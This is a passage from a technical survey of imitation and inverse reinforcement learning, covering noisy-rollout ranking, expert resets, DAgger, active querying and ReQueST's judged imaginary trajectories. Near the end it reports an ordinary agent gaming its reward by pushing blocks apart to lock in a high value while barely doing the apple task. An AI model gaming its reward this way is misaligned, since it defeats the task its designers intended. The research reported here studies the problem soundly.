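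AIRL's reward is also unreliable on noisy rollouts, because AIRL trains it on the current policy's behaviour. Chen and colleagues therefore add noise to the policy during AIRL's training as well, and correct for it with importance weights. They call this method Noisy-AIRL. The table shows the correlation between the learned and true rewards for each method and source of rollouts.

| Robot | Ranking, rollouts from clone | Curve, rollouts from clone | Ranking, rollouts from Noisy-AIRL | Curve, rollouts from Noisy-AIRL |
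|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Hopper | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Ant | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

The source of the rollouts often matters more than the loss. On Hopper, both methods fail with rollouts from the clone and work well with rollouts from Noisy-AIRL. On Ant, the best result requires changing both the rollouts and the loss, and changing only the rollouts makes the ranking method worse.

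Policies trained on SSRR's rewards scored between 2,853 and 3,944 on the three robots, while D-REX's scored between 1,574 and 2,185 and the best demonstrations about 1,200. For both methods, the experimenters trained on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true one, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown. They also used SSRR to teach a physical robot a topspin table tennis stroke from five demonstrations. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% for AIRL, and its successful returns were 32% faster than the demonstrator's.

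In *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, the same team (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) later pointed out two weaknesses of random noise. Noise has little effect while a robot is idle and a large effect during a difficult manoeuvre, so the same level can produce very different trajectories. Random behaviour is also not the worst possible. A robot that should run forward will stay roughly in place if it acts at random, but it could do worse by running backward, and noise alone will seldom make it do that.

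Other ways to make policies worse include training them with fewer demonstrations, smaller networks or a penalty that pushes most of the network's weights towards zero. On HalfCheetah, the penalty led to a policy that scored 8,022, far above SSRR's 2,853. On Ant, all three alternatives scored about 950, below the average demonstration. A medium penalty produced random behaviour while one ten times stronger worked well, so strengthening the penalty did not make policies steadily worse.

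*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) questions whether noise should be used to rank trajectories, because performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more complex domains. Its method instead infers different skill levels from demonstrations by several people, so the worse trajectories are also ones that people produced. The paper also objects that D-REX fixes its reward before training the final policy, which may then reach states absent from the demonstrations.

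## The case for starting from the expert's states or mixing in expert data

D-REX and SSRR both end by training a new policy on the learned reward, and methods that sample from the learner's current policy repeat such training each time the reward changes. Either way, the learner must search for good behaviour, which in a large environment can take far longer than fitting the reward. The fourth group of researchers accepts that a learner needs its own rollouts to find out how bad its mistakes are, but objects to searching everywhere, because the demonstrations already show where a good policy goes. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, compare the expert's states to waypoints along the shortest path through a maze, which should help anyone solving it.

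### A tree with a million paths

This search can take a long time in the tree that illustrated the case for pessimism, where only the expert's leftmost leaf gives a reward. With |A| actions at each of T steps, the tree has |A|^T paths, so with two actions and 20 steps there are 1,048,576. A run that ends at any other leaf earns nothing and provides no information about which of the remaining leaves has the reward. A learner that tries the paths in random order, without repeats, would need about 524,000 runs on average, which would take about six days at one run a second.

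Swamy and colleagues use this tree to prove that methods that train the policy from the usual start need, in the worst case, on the order of |A|^T interactions to come within half of the best possible total. This lower bound holds whether the learner trains on the latest candidate reward or on the average of all the candidates. The learner may also have to search again in the next round, because the adversary can move the reward to another leaf.

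Behaviour cloning would solve this tree after one demonstration, since it only has to copy the expert's path. The tree is hard for the methods only because they don't use the demonstrations while training the policy. Pessimism avoids the search by lowering Q-values, while the fourth group changes where the learner starts or what data it trains on.

### Working backwards from the expert's states

Resetting the learner to states the expert visited makes the tree easy to solve. The learner starts at the expert's last decision and tries both actions, one of which earns the reward. It then starts one decision earlier, tries both actions again, and from there follows what it has already learned. With twenty decisions and two tries at each, this takes 40 short runs.

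Swamy and colleagues build two algorithms on this idea. The first, moment matching by dynamic programming (MMDP), trains a separate policy for every step of the task:

1. Begin with the last step. Reset the learner to states that the expert visited at that step.
2. Take one random action, then follow the policies already trained for the later steps until the task ends.
3. Choose the policy for this step that leaves the smallest gap to the expert under the worst candidate reward.
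4. Move one step earlier and repeat.

A task of 1,000 steps would need 1,000 policies, so the second algorithm, no-regret moment matching (NRMM), trains a single one:

1. Pick a step at random and reset the learner to a state the expert visited at that step.
2. Take one random action, then follow the current policy to the end.
3. Fit the reward by comparing complete demonstrations with complete rollouts of the learner.
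4. Add up the fitted reward from the reset onwards. This total is a sampled Q-value for the random action.
5. Update the policy so that, in the expert's states, it prefers actions with high sampled Q-values. Use the samples from every round so far, and add a bonus for randomness.

In step 3, the background trajectories are still ordinary rollouts from the usual start. The resets change the data for the Q-values and the policy, and affect the reward only through the resulting policy. Swamy and colleagues prove that fitting the reward to the partial runs from step 2 instead would be noisier. If the reward varies independently from step to step, the estimate's variance in a 1,000-step task would be about 500 times larger.

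Each round of either algorithm needs at most on the order of

log(|Π||F|/δ) × T³|A|²/ε²

interactions. Here |Π| and |F| are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards, ε is the error allowed in that round, and δ is the accepted probability of missing it. If the tree grows from 20 steps to 40, the number of paths rises from about a million to about a trillion. The bound rises only about sixteenfold, by a factor of eight from T³ and a factor of two from the logarithm. MMDP finishes after T rounds, while the number of rounds NRMM needs depends on the task.

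### The price of skipping the start

Both algorithms are fast, but with an average training error of ε, they can end up as much as εT² worse than the expert, and in some tasks they do.

The road-and-ditch example shows why. A learner that swerves with probability p at the first step, and drives perfectly otherwise, loses 9p on average on a real trip. NRMM's practice runs start at any of the ten steps with equal probability, so nine in ten begin after the first step and contain no mistake. The average gap over the practice runs is therefore 0.9p, or 0.09p per step, and the real loss is 100 times the per-step gap. With runs from the usual start, the real loss was only ten times the per-step gap.

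Behaviour cloning has the same worst case and needs no interaction. Swamy and colleagues answer that practice runs let the learner tell harmful mistakes from harmless ones. Suppose a ten-step road has three lanes, the expert stays in the middle, and each step in the right-hand lane loses one point. The learner's policy for the second step drifts one lane to the right with probability 0.2, and its later policies hold their lane. Behaviour cloning copies the expert at the first step and stays in the middle, so the drift loses 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 points on average. MMDP trains the first step last, using practice runs that include the drift. It can therefore learn that moving left first is safer, because a drift then ends in the middle lane and loses no points.

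This advantage disappears if no action can compensate for the mistake, as with the ditch.

### FILTER

Runs from expert states need less searching than runs from the usual start, but their worst case is worse. FILTER (fast inverted loop training via expert resets) mixes the two by starting each practice run from an expert state with probability α and from the usual start otherwise. Setting α to 1 gives NRMM, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

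Let ε be the learner's average error on runs from expert states and ε₀ its average error on runs from the usual start. FILTER's gap to the expert is at most the smaller of εT² and ε₀T. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and ε₀ = 0.02, the two bounds are 10 and 2, so the gap is at most 2. The guarantee does not limit the number of interactions needed to make ε₀ small, so this could again require an exponential search. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that proving more is difficult, because good performance on a mixture of starting points does not easily give a useful bound for either kind of start alone.

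The case for mixing therefore depends on experiments. Swamy and colleagues used three simulated robots (Walker, Hopper and HalfCheetah) and two large mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross. For the first three robots, every learner received 25 demonstrations. Behaviour cloning matches the expert with that many, so the researchers made the problem harder by sometimes replacing the policy's chosen action with a random one. The demonstrations contained no such random actions, so the learner had to recover from states that the expert never showed.

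Over ten runs per task, FILTER found strong policies significantly faster than the same method without resets on four of the five tasks. The noise handicaps behaviour cloning, but it doesn't favour FILTER over the baseline without resets, since both can practise recovering. That baseline was also a much improved version of GAIL, so the comparison is good evidence that resets help.

The best value of α differed between tasks. On the robots, 0.5 worked better than 1, perhaps because a robot that always starts in mid-stride never learns to get up to speed. In the mazes, where finding the way is the hard part, 1 worked better than lower values.

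Unlike the other runs, the maze runs had no added noise, and both FILTER and the version without resets trained on the expert's recorded steps as well as their own. When a later team ran FILTER in the large mazes without the expert's steps, it scored zero, so resets alone do not explain the maze results.

### Matching the expert instead of the optimum

That later team (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) wanted to avoid resets, which are possible in most simulators but often not on a physical robot. In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they began by asking what the learner has to achieve in each round.

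In the usual game, the learner looks for the best policy under each candidate reward. But the expert only has to score higher than the learner under that reward, so it may not be optimal. In a variant of an example from the paper, a candidate reward gives 1 at the expert's leaf of the tree and 2 at some other leaf. A learner looking for the best policy has to find the other leaf, and if the adversary moves the 2 in the next round, it has to search again and change its policy completely. If the learner only tries to match the expert, it can go left to the expert's leaf every time.

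Ren and colleagues prove that matching the expert is enough. Suppose the game lasts many rounds. Let A be the learner's average shortfall against the expert on the rewards the adversary chose. Let B be the adversary's average regret per step, meaning how much more it could have gained by choosing one fixed reward throughout. A policy picked at random from all the rounds then falls short of the expert on the true reward by at most

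A + B × T.

The true reward is one of the fixed rewards the adversary could have chosen, so the average shortfall on it cannot exceed the shortfall on the adversary's best fixed choice. That shortfall is at most A plus the regret. If A is 0.2, B is 0.01 and the task has ten steps, the learner is at most 0.3 worse than the expert. The adversary's regret shrinks as the rounds continue, so A eventually dominates the bound. A only has to be small on average, so the learner can fail to match the expert in some rounds.

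*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) calls this aim local search. Its own method uses a learned model of the environment during deployment to plan how to recover from the learner's mistakes.

Local search has a drawback for anyone who wants to reuse the learned reward. A learner that always goes left never visits the leaf with the 2, so its rollouts cannot correct the reward's error there. The error doesn't harm the policy, but it would mislead a new learner that used the same reward to search the whole tree.

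### HyPE and HyPER

Ren and colleagues satisfy the requirement with hybrid reinforcement learning, which trains on a mixture of the learner's own experience and recorded data. Their first method, HyPE (hybrid policy emulation), works as follows:

1. Raise the reward on the demonstrations and lower it on the learner's rollouts.
2. Run the current policy, and combine its new trajectories with an equal number drawn from the demonstrations.
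3. Fit the Q-values to this mixture under the current reward, and improve the policy with them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then return to step 1.

The expert data includes examples of success, so the learner doesn't have to reach a rewarding state by chance. If steps 2 and 3 run M times per round, the learner's shortfall against the expert is at most on the order of T²/√M. When M equals T², this bound grows in proportion to T. The result requires strong assumptions about the environment and the class of Q-functions, and Ren and colleagues warn that HyPE's efficiency depends on them.

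Their second method, HyPER (hybrid policy emulation with resets), fits a model of the environment to the same kind of mixture and trains the policy inside the model. The model can start from any state, so HyPER can use expert resets without needing them in the real environment. The learner runs in the real environment only to evaluate its policy and collect data for the model.

HyPER's bound contains the term 2√ε_M × T², where ε_M is the model's average error and T is the number of steps in the task. For a ten-step task and a model error of 0.01, this term is 20. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the total rewards of any two policies can differ by at most 20 over ten steps. The bound is therefore informative only when the model is very accurate.

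Ren and colleagues tested HyPE and HyPER on four simulated robots (Ant, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker) with 64 demonstrations, again with random actions to stop behaviour cloning from matching the expert. Both methods approached the expert's performance much faster than behaviour cloning, IQ-Learn, FILTER and two other baselines, and their lead grew with the difficulty of the task. HyPER ran for only 150,000 steps, compared with a million for the model-free methods. HyPE has the same worst-case bound as FILTER, so theory does not predict its advantage. Ren and colleagues suggest that HyPE does better because it learns from the expert's actions as well as the expert's states.

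With only five demonstrations, HyPE was still the fastest of the model-free methods, but HyPER performed poorly, probably because five demonstrations are too few to fit an accurate model. Other recordings might supply the missing data.

The large mazes were harder. All the baseline methods that interact with the environment scored zero. HyPE made some progress but overtook behaviour cloning only when the researchers added resets in the real environment. HyPER overtook cloning without those resets, and it reached cloning's level with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with resets needed. But recordings were plentiful in this test, and the researchers pretrained HyPER's model on 80,000 recorded steps because samples of 10,000 or 25,000 left parts of the maze with very little coverage.

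### Expert data in the replay buffer

Many reinforcement learning algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random batches from it. This makes it easy to add expert data to an existing method. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) tests two ways to do this.

Expert replay bootstrapping fills half of each training batch with the expert's recorded steps. The current reward model scores these steps, so their rewards change as the model improves. SQIL, an earlier method, also adds expert steps but always gives them a reward of 1 and the learner's steps a reward of 0. It therefore produces no reward function to use elsewhere.

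The second, expert Q bootstrapping, corrects the Q-values at those steps. An algorithm normally estimates the value of the next state from the action its own policy would take there. If the policy is still poor, the estimate is too low, even in a state from which the expert does very well. The recording contains the expert's next action, so Wu and Choudhury use both actions:

value of next state = α log(exp(Q(expert's action)/α) + exp(Q(learner's action)/α)),

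which is IQ-Learn's soft value for just two actions, with α setting how strongly the larger Q-value dominates. With α = 1, if the learner's action has a Q-value of 2 and the expert's has a Q-value of 6, the result is about 6.02. They keep the learner's action in the formula because the policy seeks out high Q-values, so its choices help to expose values that are too high by mistake.

The table shows how many rounds of training a maximum entropy method needed to reach 70% of the expert's return, averaged over five seeds.

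| Robot | No expert data in training | Expert steps added | Expert steps and Q-value correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 126 | 83 | 7 |
| HalfCheetah | 245 | 234 | 115 |
| Walker2d | 296 | 160 | 88 |
| Ant | 242 | 129 | 93 |

Each round uses 5,000 environment steps to train the policy and 10,000 to fit the reward, so on Hopper the total falls from about 1.9 million steps to 105,000. Expert steps alone helped little on HalfCheetah, where most of the gain came from the Q-value correction. The additions also helped most variants of f-IRL, but in one variant the full combination did not improve Walker2d's real return.

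Wu and Choudhury also varied the share of expert data. Shares of 25%, 50% and 75% gave similar results, but batches with only expert steps did worse. The reward is high on all expert steps, so the learner's own rollouts are still needed to lower the Q-values elsewhere. Without them, the estimates drift upwards.

### When the learner cannot follow the expert

The guarantees for FILTER, HyPE and HyPER assume the realizable case, in which the learner could in principle act exactly as the expert does. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue that this assumption is often false. For example, a car's sensors miss hand gestures that a human driver understands, and a humanoid robot has different joints from a person.

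Resetting the learner to expert states can fail in two ways. First, the learner may be unable to reach those states on its own. A robot might complete a backflip when it starts halfway through, but never get to the halfway point from the ground. Second, the learner may reach an expert state but be unable to continue as the expert would. A robot arm can bring a peg close to a hole but lack the sense of touch needed to insert it.

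The expert may drive a small car through a low tunnel, while the learner drives a lorry that has to take a bypass. If all the learner's practice runs start from the expert's states, many start inside or beyond the tunnel, and those runs give the learner no practice on the bypass.

Some assumption is needed to make progress. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound for policy classes that exclude the expert and contain up to 2^T policies, where T is the horizon. In the worst case, finding a good policy takes about as many queries as there are policies in the class, whether the queries go to the expert or to a simulator that can start from any state. With a horizon of 20, that could again mean about a million queries.

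Their assumption concerns how much the learner can improve within its own limits. For the learner's current policy and a candidate reward, it compares the average improvement at the expert's states if the learner could choose any action with the best average improvement that a policy in its class can achieve. If these are 3 and 2.5, the difference is 0.5. The policy completeness error, ε_Π, is the largest such difference over all the learner's policies and all candidate rewards. It can be small even if the learner cannot copy the expert's actions, as long as other actions do nearly as well.

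GUITAR (guiding imitators with arbitrary resets) trains the policy backwards from the end of the task, as MMDP does, but can start its runs from any chosen set of states. With expert states and unlimited demonstrations, its gap to the expert is at most

Tε_Π + T²ε + T√(ln|R|/n),

where ε is the error in training the policy, |R| is the number of candidate rewards and n is the number of rounds. The first term is the cost of misspecification, and no amount of practice reduces it. More practice reduces the second term, and more rounds reduce the third. For a task of 100 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, suppose that ε_Π is 0.1, ε is 0.001, and there are 1,000 candidate rewards and 1,000 rounds. The terms are then 10, 10 and about 8, so the learner falls short by at most 28 points out of 100.

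The first term grows only linearly in T if ε_Π stays roughly constant as tasks get longer. But ε_Π can be as large as T, in which case the term also grows with T². Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also acknowledge that their condition ignores whether any policy can recover from a mistake, which is the central difficulty in the road and ditch example.

### Choosing better starting states

If the learner can't follow the expert, it should practise in the states that the best policy available to it would visit, which for the lorry means the bypass. Nobody knows this policy in advance, but other recordings may cover its states. Logs from ordinary lorry drivers would include the bypass even if none of them drives especially well. GUITAR uses such logs only as starting points and still fits the reward to the expert's demonstrations, so it doesn't need to imitate the lorry drivers.

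The coverage coefficient measures how useful the logs are. It is the largest ratio, across all states, of the share of time the best available policy spends in a state to the share of time the logs spend there. If the bypass makes up 60% of the lorry's best route but only 12% of the logs, the ratio for the bypass is 5. If the logs omit any state on that route, the coefficient is infinite and the guarantee fails. If the coefficient is small and there are enough logged steps, adding the logs improves on using expert states alone.

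Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested this with a four-legged robot in a small maze. In one version, a barrier blocked the expert's route, so the robot had to find an entirely different one. In the other, a time limit kept the robot from reaching the second half of the maze. They compared three learners that used the same demonstrations and differed only in their starting states. One began at the usual start, FILTER began at the expert's states, and GUITAR began at states from the best policy the robot could carry out. With the barrier, only GUITAR solved the maze, over ten seeds. With the time limit, GUITAR learned faster than FILTER, over five seeds.

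The ranking supports the theory, but the test was as favourable to GUITAR as possible. The starting states came from the policy the learner was trying to find, which gives a coverage coefficient of 1, the best possible value. A team that already had this policy would have little reason to train another, so in practice the logs would come from a worse one. The benefit would then depend on how much of the right route those logs included.

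In a second experiment, the researchers altered the limb lengths and joint ranges of the learner's simulated robots, so that the expert's recorded poses no longer fitted them. FILTER could not run, because resetting to an expert state would have meant deforming the robot. GUITAR, again with starting states from the best available policy, learned faster than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, while the behaviour cloning policies performed poorly.

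## The case for asking a person about states the demonstrations miss

If the lorry's practice runs start on the bypass, it can learn to drive there, but it can't learn from practice what the expert would want it to do. The fifth group of researchers holds that a person has to provide this information, because rollouts show only how the environment works.

In the InitShift tree, one question is enough to rank the two leaves the learner can reach. If the expert would go left from the left branch, leaf 3 must be at least as good as leaf 4. Since an expert's time is limited, the group's methods differ mainly in their choice of states and questions.

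### DAgger

The best-known method is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It asks the expert for actions and works in a loop:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the action they would take there.
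4. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole set, and return to step 2.

At the end, the experimenters keep the policy that does best in validation.

Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average error per step of the best single policy in the learner's class, measured over the states that all the rounds' policies visited. Let u be the recoverability constant of Swamy and colleagues, the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has a total cost of at most

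expert's cost + uTε + a constant.

The first part of the proof uses the fact that, when the learner is retrained each round on all the data so far, its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Each round's loss is measured on the states that round's policy visited, so at least one policy must have a loss about that low on its own states. The second part replaces the learner with the expert one step at a time, starting from the end of the task. Each disagreement between them then accounts for at most u of the difference in their performance.

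With 100 steps, an error of 0.01 and a u of 2, the middle term is 2. The corresponding term for behaviour cloning is T²ε, or 100, the maximum possible. But if no one can undo a mistake, as in the ditch, u grows with T and DAgger's term also reaches 100. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their approach then does not guarantee an improvement over cloning, and other lower bounds hold even for learners that can query the expert freely. The comparison also assumes the same ε for both methods, but DAgger's learner has to fit the expert's actions in a wider range of states. If its policy class is too simple for that, more labels will not reduce the error.

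Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a human expert and a simple linear controller. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. More demonstrations did not help behaviour cloning, because most laps were very similar and showed no recoveries. With DAgger, the expert labelled about one lap per round, and after 15 rounds the learned policy kept the kart from ever falling off.

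In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations never showed how to escape. DAgger's policies eventually learned to escape and travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 or so.

### Labelling without control

The kart could fall off the track without harm because the game put it back in the centre each time. On a real road, the early rollouts in step 2 would be dangerous. Laskey and colleagues' DART avoids these rollouts by adding noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations.

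A second problem is that the person labels states without being in control. Drivers steer by making small corrections and watching the car respond. If the car ignores the person's steering, their labels may differ from how they would really drive.

Ross and colleagues allow a partial remedy, in which the expert's action replaces the learner's at each step with a probability β that falls each round. On Mario, halving β each round raised the distance slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030. But with β at 0.5 and five decisions a second, each spell of expert control lasts only 0.4 seconds on average, which a planning program can manage but a human driver could not.

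It is more natural for a person to watch the learner and take over when it gets into trouble. The controls then respond normally, and the recorded recovery supplies the labels. In the road and ditch example, the learner that swerves at one step in ten enters the ditch on 65% of its trips. If a supervisor stops nine out of ten swerves, this falls to about 10%. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2017 method by Saunders and colleagues in which a person blocks unsafe actions during training.

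The supervisor must watch every run and react in time. A learner can reduce this work by using a risk estimate to call the supervisor only when it is uncertain or a bad outcome seems likely. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) mentions two early examples: an agent from 2011 that asks for advice when it is uncertain about the reward, and a 2018 method that chooses its questions by value at risk, the loss that a policy would exceed only with some small probability.

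Such a trigger fails when the learner is confident and wrong. Setting its threshold also involves a trade-off, which Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics. Fewer interventions may reduce costs, but withholding necessary help can make the robot less safe.

Interventions also limit the data. If the supervisor always acts before the wheels leave the road, the recordings show how to steer away from the edge but not how to get back onto the road from the verge. A learner that later drives unsupervised may still end up there.

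### Asking what matters

Correcting failures one by one takes many demonstrations, and a person may be able to reduce that number by explaining a failure. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, give the example of a household robot that was trained only on ceramic and metal mugs and crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner demonstrates the correct behaviour once. The method then searches for the smallest edit to the image of the scene that makes the robot's existing policy act as the owner did, such as turning the mug ceramic. The owner sees the result and says whether the material matters to the task. If it doesn't, the method copies the demonstration with other materials and retrains the policy on the copies.

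One test environment has 81 colours, so if colour is irrelevant there, a single demonstration could supply examples for all of them. Peng and colleagues report that in experiments with real users, the method reduced the number of demonstrations needed. It requires a reliable image editor and a predefined list of the kinds of property that may change.

The question about the mug's material is about the reward. A DAgger label gives only an action, which may reveal little about the reward. In the ditch, for example, both actions have the same result, so the expert's choice cannot show how bad the ditch is.

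### AceIRL: where to explore and ask

Lindner and colleagues infer rewards from the expert's answers. Their algorithm is given neither a model of how the environment works nor a description of what the expert would do. It begins each episode from the usual start and receives the expert's recommended action in every state it reaches.

The learner needs to explore because it can't easily interpret a recommendation without knowing where the actions lead. In their illustration, four paths lead to different objects. The expert may prefer the treasure to the carrot but still recommend the carrot's path because the treasure is very hard to reach. A learner unaware of that difficulty would conclude that the expert prefers the carrot.

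The method, AceIRL, tries to identify the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. A reward belongs to this set if we can write it as

r(s,a) = V(s) − (expected V(s′)) − A(s,a),

where s′ is the next state, V is any value assigned to each state, and A is zero for the actions the expert takes and zero or more for the others. (All three may also depend on the time step.) The learner estimates the expert's actions and the transition probabilities by counting. Its uncertainty about the reward of an action at step h is proportional to (T − h)/√n, where n is the number of times it has tried that action, so four times as many tries halve the uncertainty.

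The simple version of AceIRL uses this uncertainty as a reward and explores wherever it can collect the most. The full version makes two changes:

- It predicts how often a planned round of exploration will visit each state, and chooses the plan that should leave the least uncertainty afterwards.
- It ignores uncertainty that affects only policies it has already ruled out as clearly worse than the best.

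With S states, A actions, task length T and rewards of at most R, both versions need at most on the order of T⁵R²SA/ε² samples (times logarithmic factors) to reach an accuracy of ε. Halving ε multiplies this bound by 4, and doubling the task length multiplies it by 32. The full version also has a second bound, which can be lower if the expert's action is clearly better than the alternatives in every state.

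The estimated set is accurate if, for every reward in the true feasible set, it contains one that leads to nearly as good a policy, and vice versa. Exploration therefore removes the uncertainty from limited data but not the ambiguity of the problem itself. Even after unlimited answers, the set contains the reward that is zero everywhere.

### Querying any state directly

In 2021, Metelli and colleagues studied an easier setting, in which the learner can choose any state and action and receive a sampled next state and the expert's action, without having to reach the chosen state first. In the worst case, AceIRL's bound matches the bound for sampling every state equally often in that easier setting.

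The experiments give a better idea of how many extra samples travelling requires. Lindner and colleagues measured how many samples each method needed to find a policy that fell short of the best possible policy by less than 40% of the gap between the best and the worst, averaged over 50 seeds. TRAVEL is the method of Metelli and colleagues, adapted to plan in the estimated environment.

| Environment | Random exploration | AceIRL, simple | AceIRL, full | TRAVEL, any state on request |
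|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 | 1,560 |
| Double Chain | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 | 1,120 |
| Chain | 161 | 153 | 142 | 76 |
| Gridworld | 45 | 46 | 48 | 35 |
| Random environments | 22 | 23 | 21 | 27 |

In the first two environments, where the learner has to follow long paths, AceIRL needed 7 to 10 times as many samples as direct queries. In the random environments, direct queries offered no advantage. On Four Paths, the full version of AceIRL explored much better than the simple one, but it has to update its plan often. With 200 episodes between updates instead of 50, it needed 16,160 samples, nearly as many as random exploration. All these environments are small, and the expert is a program.

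In practice, the two halves of a direct query differ greatly in difficulty, because a person's action is much easier to learn than its outcome. We can describe an icy bend to a driver and ask what they would do, without taking anyone there. Finding out what the car would do on the ice requires a simulator or a real attempt.

### Changing the environment for the expert

Demonstrations in a different environment can remove the ambiguity that AceIRL leaves, while more questions about the same environment do not. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the conditions under which the expert demonstrates, such as an object's weight or the starting position. They assume that changing the conditions is less of a burden than using the expert's time.

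The InitShift tree shows how this saves demonstrations. Suppose the expert follows the maximum entropy model and so sometimes takes the worse option. From the root, the expert goes left about 28% of the time, so 100 demonstrations contain about 28 choices between leaves 3 and 4. If the learner asks the expert to start on the left branch, every demonstration contains this choice. The expert picks leaf 3 about 88% of the time, and the learner can also use that frequency to estimate how much better leaf 3 is.

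The method first cycles through all the available conditions to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then chooses the conditions that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. Villin and colleagues prove that, after n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward under any of the available conditions shrinks roughly as 1/n, however many conditions there are. They report that the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the degree of randomness in the expert's choices is known.

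### ReQueST: judging imagined behaviour

Although Villin and colleagues ask for better demonstrations, they still infer the reward from actions. One can also ask a person for the reward itself, and the learner doesn't have to visit a state for the person to judge it. ReQueST, from Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, learns a reward from imagined trajectories before the agent acts on it:

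1. Train a generative model on recorded trajectories. It can produce starting states, predict what follows from an action, and estimate how likely any trajectory τ is.
2. Use the model to create trajectories that would be informative to ask about.
3. Have a person label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and train an ensemble of networks to predict the labels. Each label has a fixed reward.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the person is satisfied, then let an agent plan with the learned model and reward.

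Step 2 looks for the trajectory that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where J measures how informative the trajectory is, p is its probability under the generative model, and λ sets the importance of realism. ReQueST uses four versions of J, each with a different purpose:

- *Uncertainty* favours trajectories on which the networks disagree, since a label there is likely to change the reward.
- *High predicted reward* finds behaviour that the reward model wrongly rates as good, which an agent would otherwise exploit.
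- *Low predicted reward* finds unsafe states, which ordinary data seldom contain.
- *Novelty* favours trajectories far from those the person has already labelled.

The main test was a navigation task with a goal and a trap. The agent started in the lower left corner during training, far from the trap, but in the upper right corner during the test, where it had to go around the trap. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. In two baselines, a person labeled real rollouts from either a random policy or the current best one. Their reward models learned of no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

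The high-reward trajectories also exposed an error in the reward model, which had learned from the demonstrations that moving up and to the right was always good, even past the goal. The first of these trajectories went to the upper-right corner, and the error disappeared once the simulated user labelled them neutral.

The navigation task suited ReQueST unusually well, because each imagined trajectory was a single jump from the start to any point on the map. Reddy and colleagues describe the set-up as a sanity check, in which unrealistic queries should work best. When the agent started in the same place in testing as in training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. On a car-racing game, it beat them even without a change in starting point, mainly because the baselines' rollouts rarely left the road. A program with access to the true reward supplied all the labels,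 so these experiments do not show how well a person would judge the imagined trajectories.

### Apples, cliffs and human contractors

Rahtz and colleagues tried ReQueST with human judgements in a three-dimensional arena. The agent sees the arena in the first person and has to eat three apples, one behind a gate. In one version, the arena has no walls, and falling off the edge is unsafe. In the other, the distance between two blocks determines an ordinary agent's reward, and touching the blocks is unsafe.

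Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe, producing 15,000 trajectories for the generative model. Contractors then spent 10 hours watching clips generated by the model and drawing a curve for each to show how the reward should rise and fall. They judged 500 clips of random behaviour, then 200 that the researchers had optimised for high or low predicted reward.

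In the arena with the cliff, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent ate all three apples, but it fell off more than 900 times during training even in the best case. ReQueST's agent ate two on average, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events. Even a twentyfold reduction from 900 leaves 45 falls. The contractors caused all the falls in ReQueST's training while exploring, and Rahtz and colleagues say they did not try very hard to prevent them. The trained agent also made a few errors.

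To test whether the agent had learned to avoid the edge only because the contractors sometimes fell off, the researchers removed every unsafe trajectory, retrained the generative model and collected new judgements. The agent's safety did not change significantly.

In the arena with the blocks, the ordinary agent pushed the blocks apart to lock its reward at a high value and barely ate any apples. Only ReQueST's agent could do the task, though it had more safety violations than in the arena with the cliff because the blocks were hard to avoid in the smaller arenas. The contractors supplied only part of its reward. Their curves rated closeness to an apple, so an agent that maximised them would have stood beside one indefinitely. The researchers therefore added a hand-written bonus of 100 for making an apple disappear.

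### What people can judge

The agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 judged clips, while the generative model's predictions kept improving with more data. The model took up 94% of the contractors' hours, so most of the human effort went into showing how the arena works, which other methods learn from rollouts. Twenty people could share this work because it required only walking around an arena, not a rare skill like flying a helicopter safely. The work was monotonous, and some contractors reported mild motion sickness.

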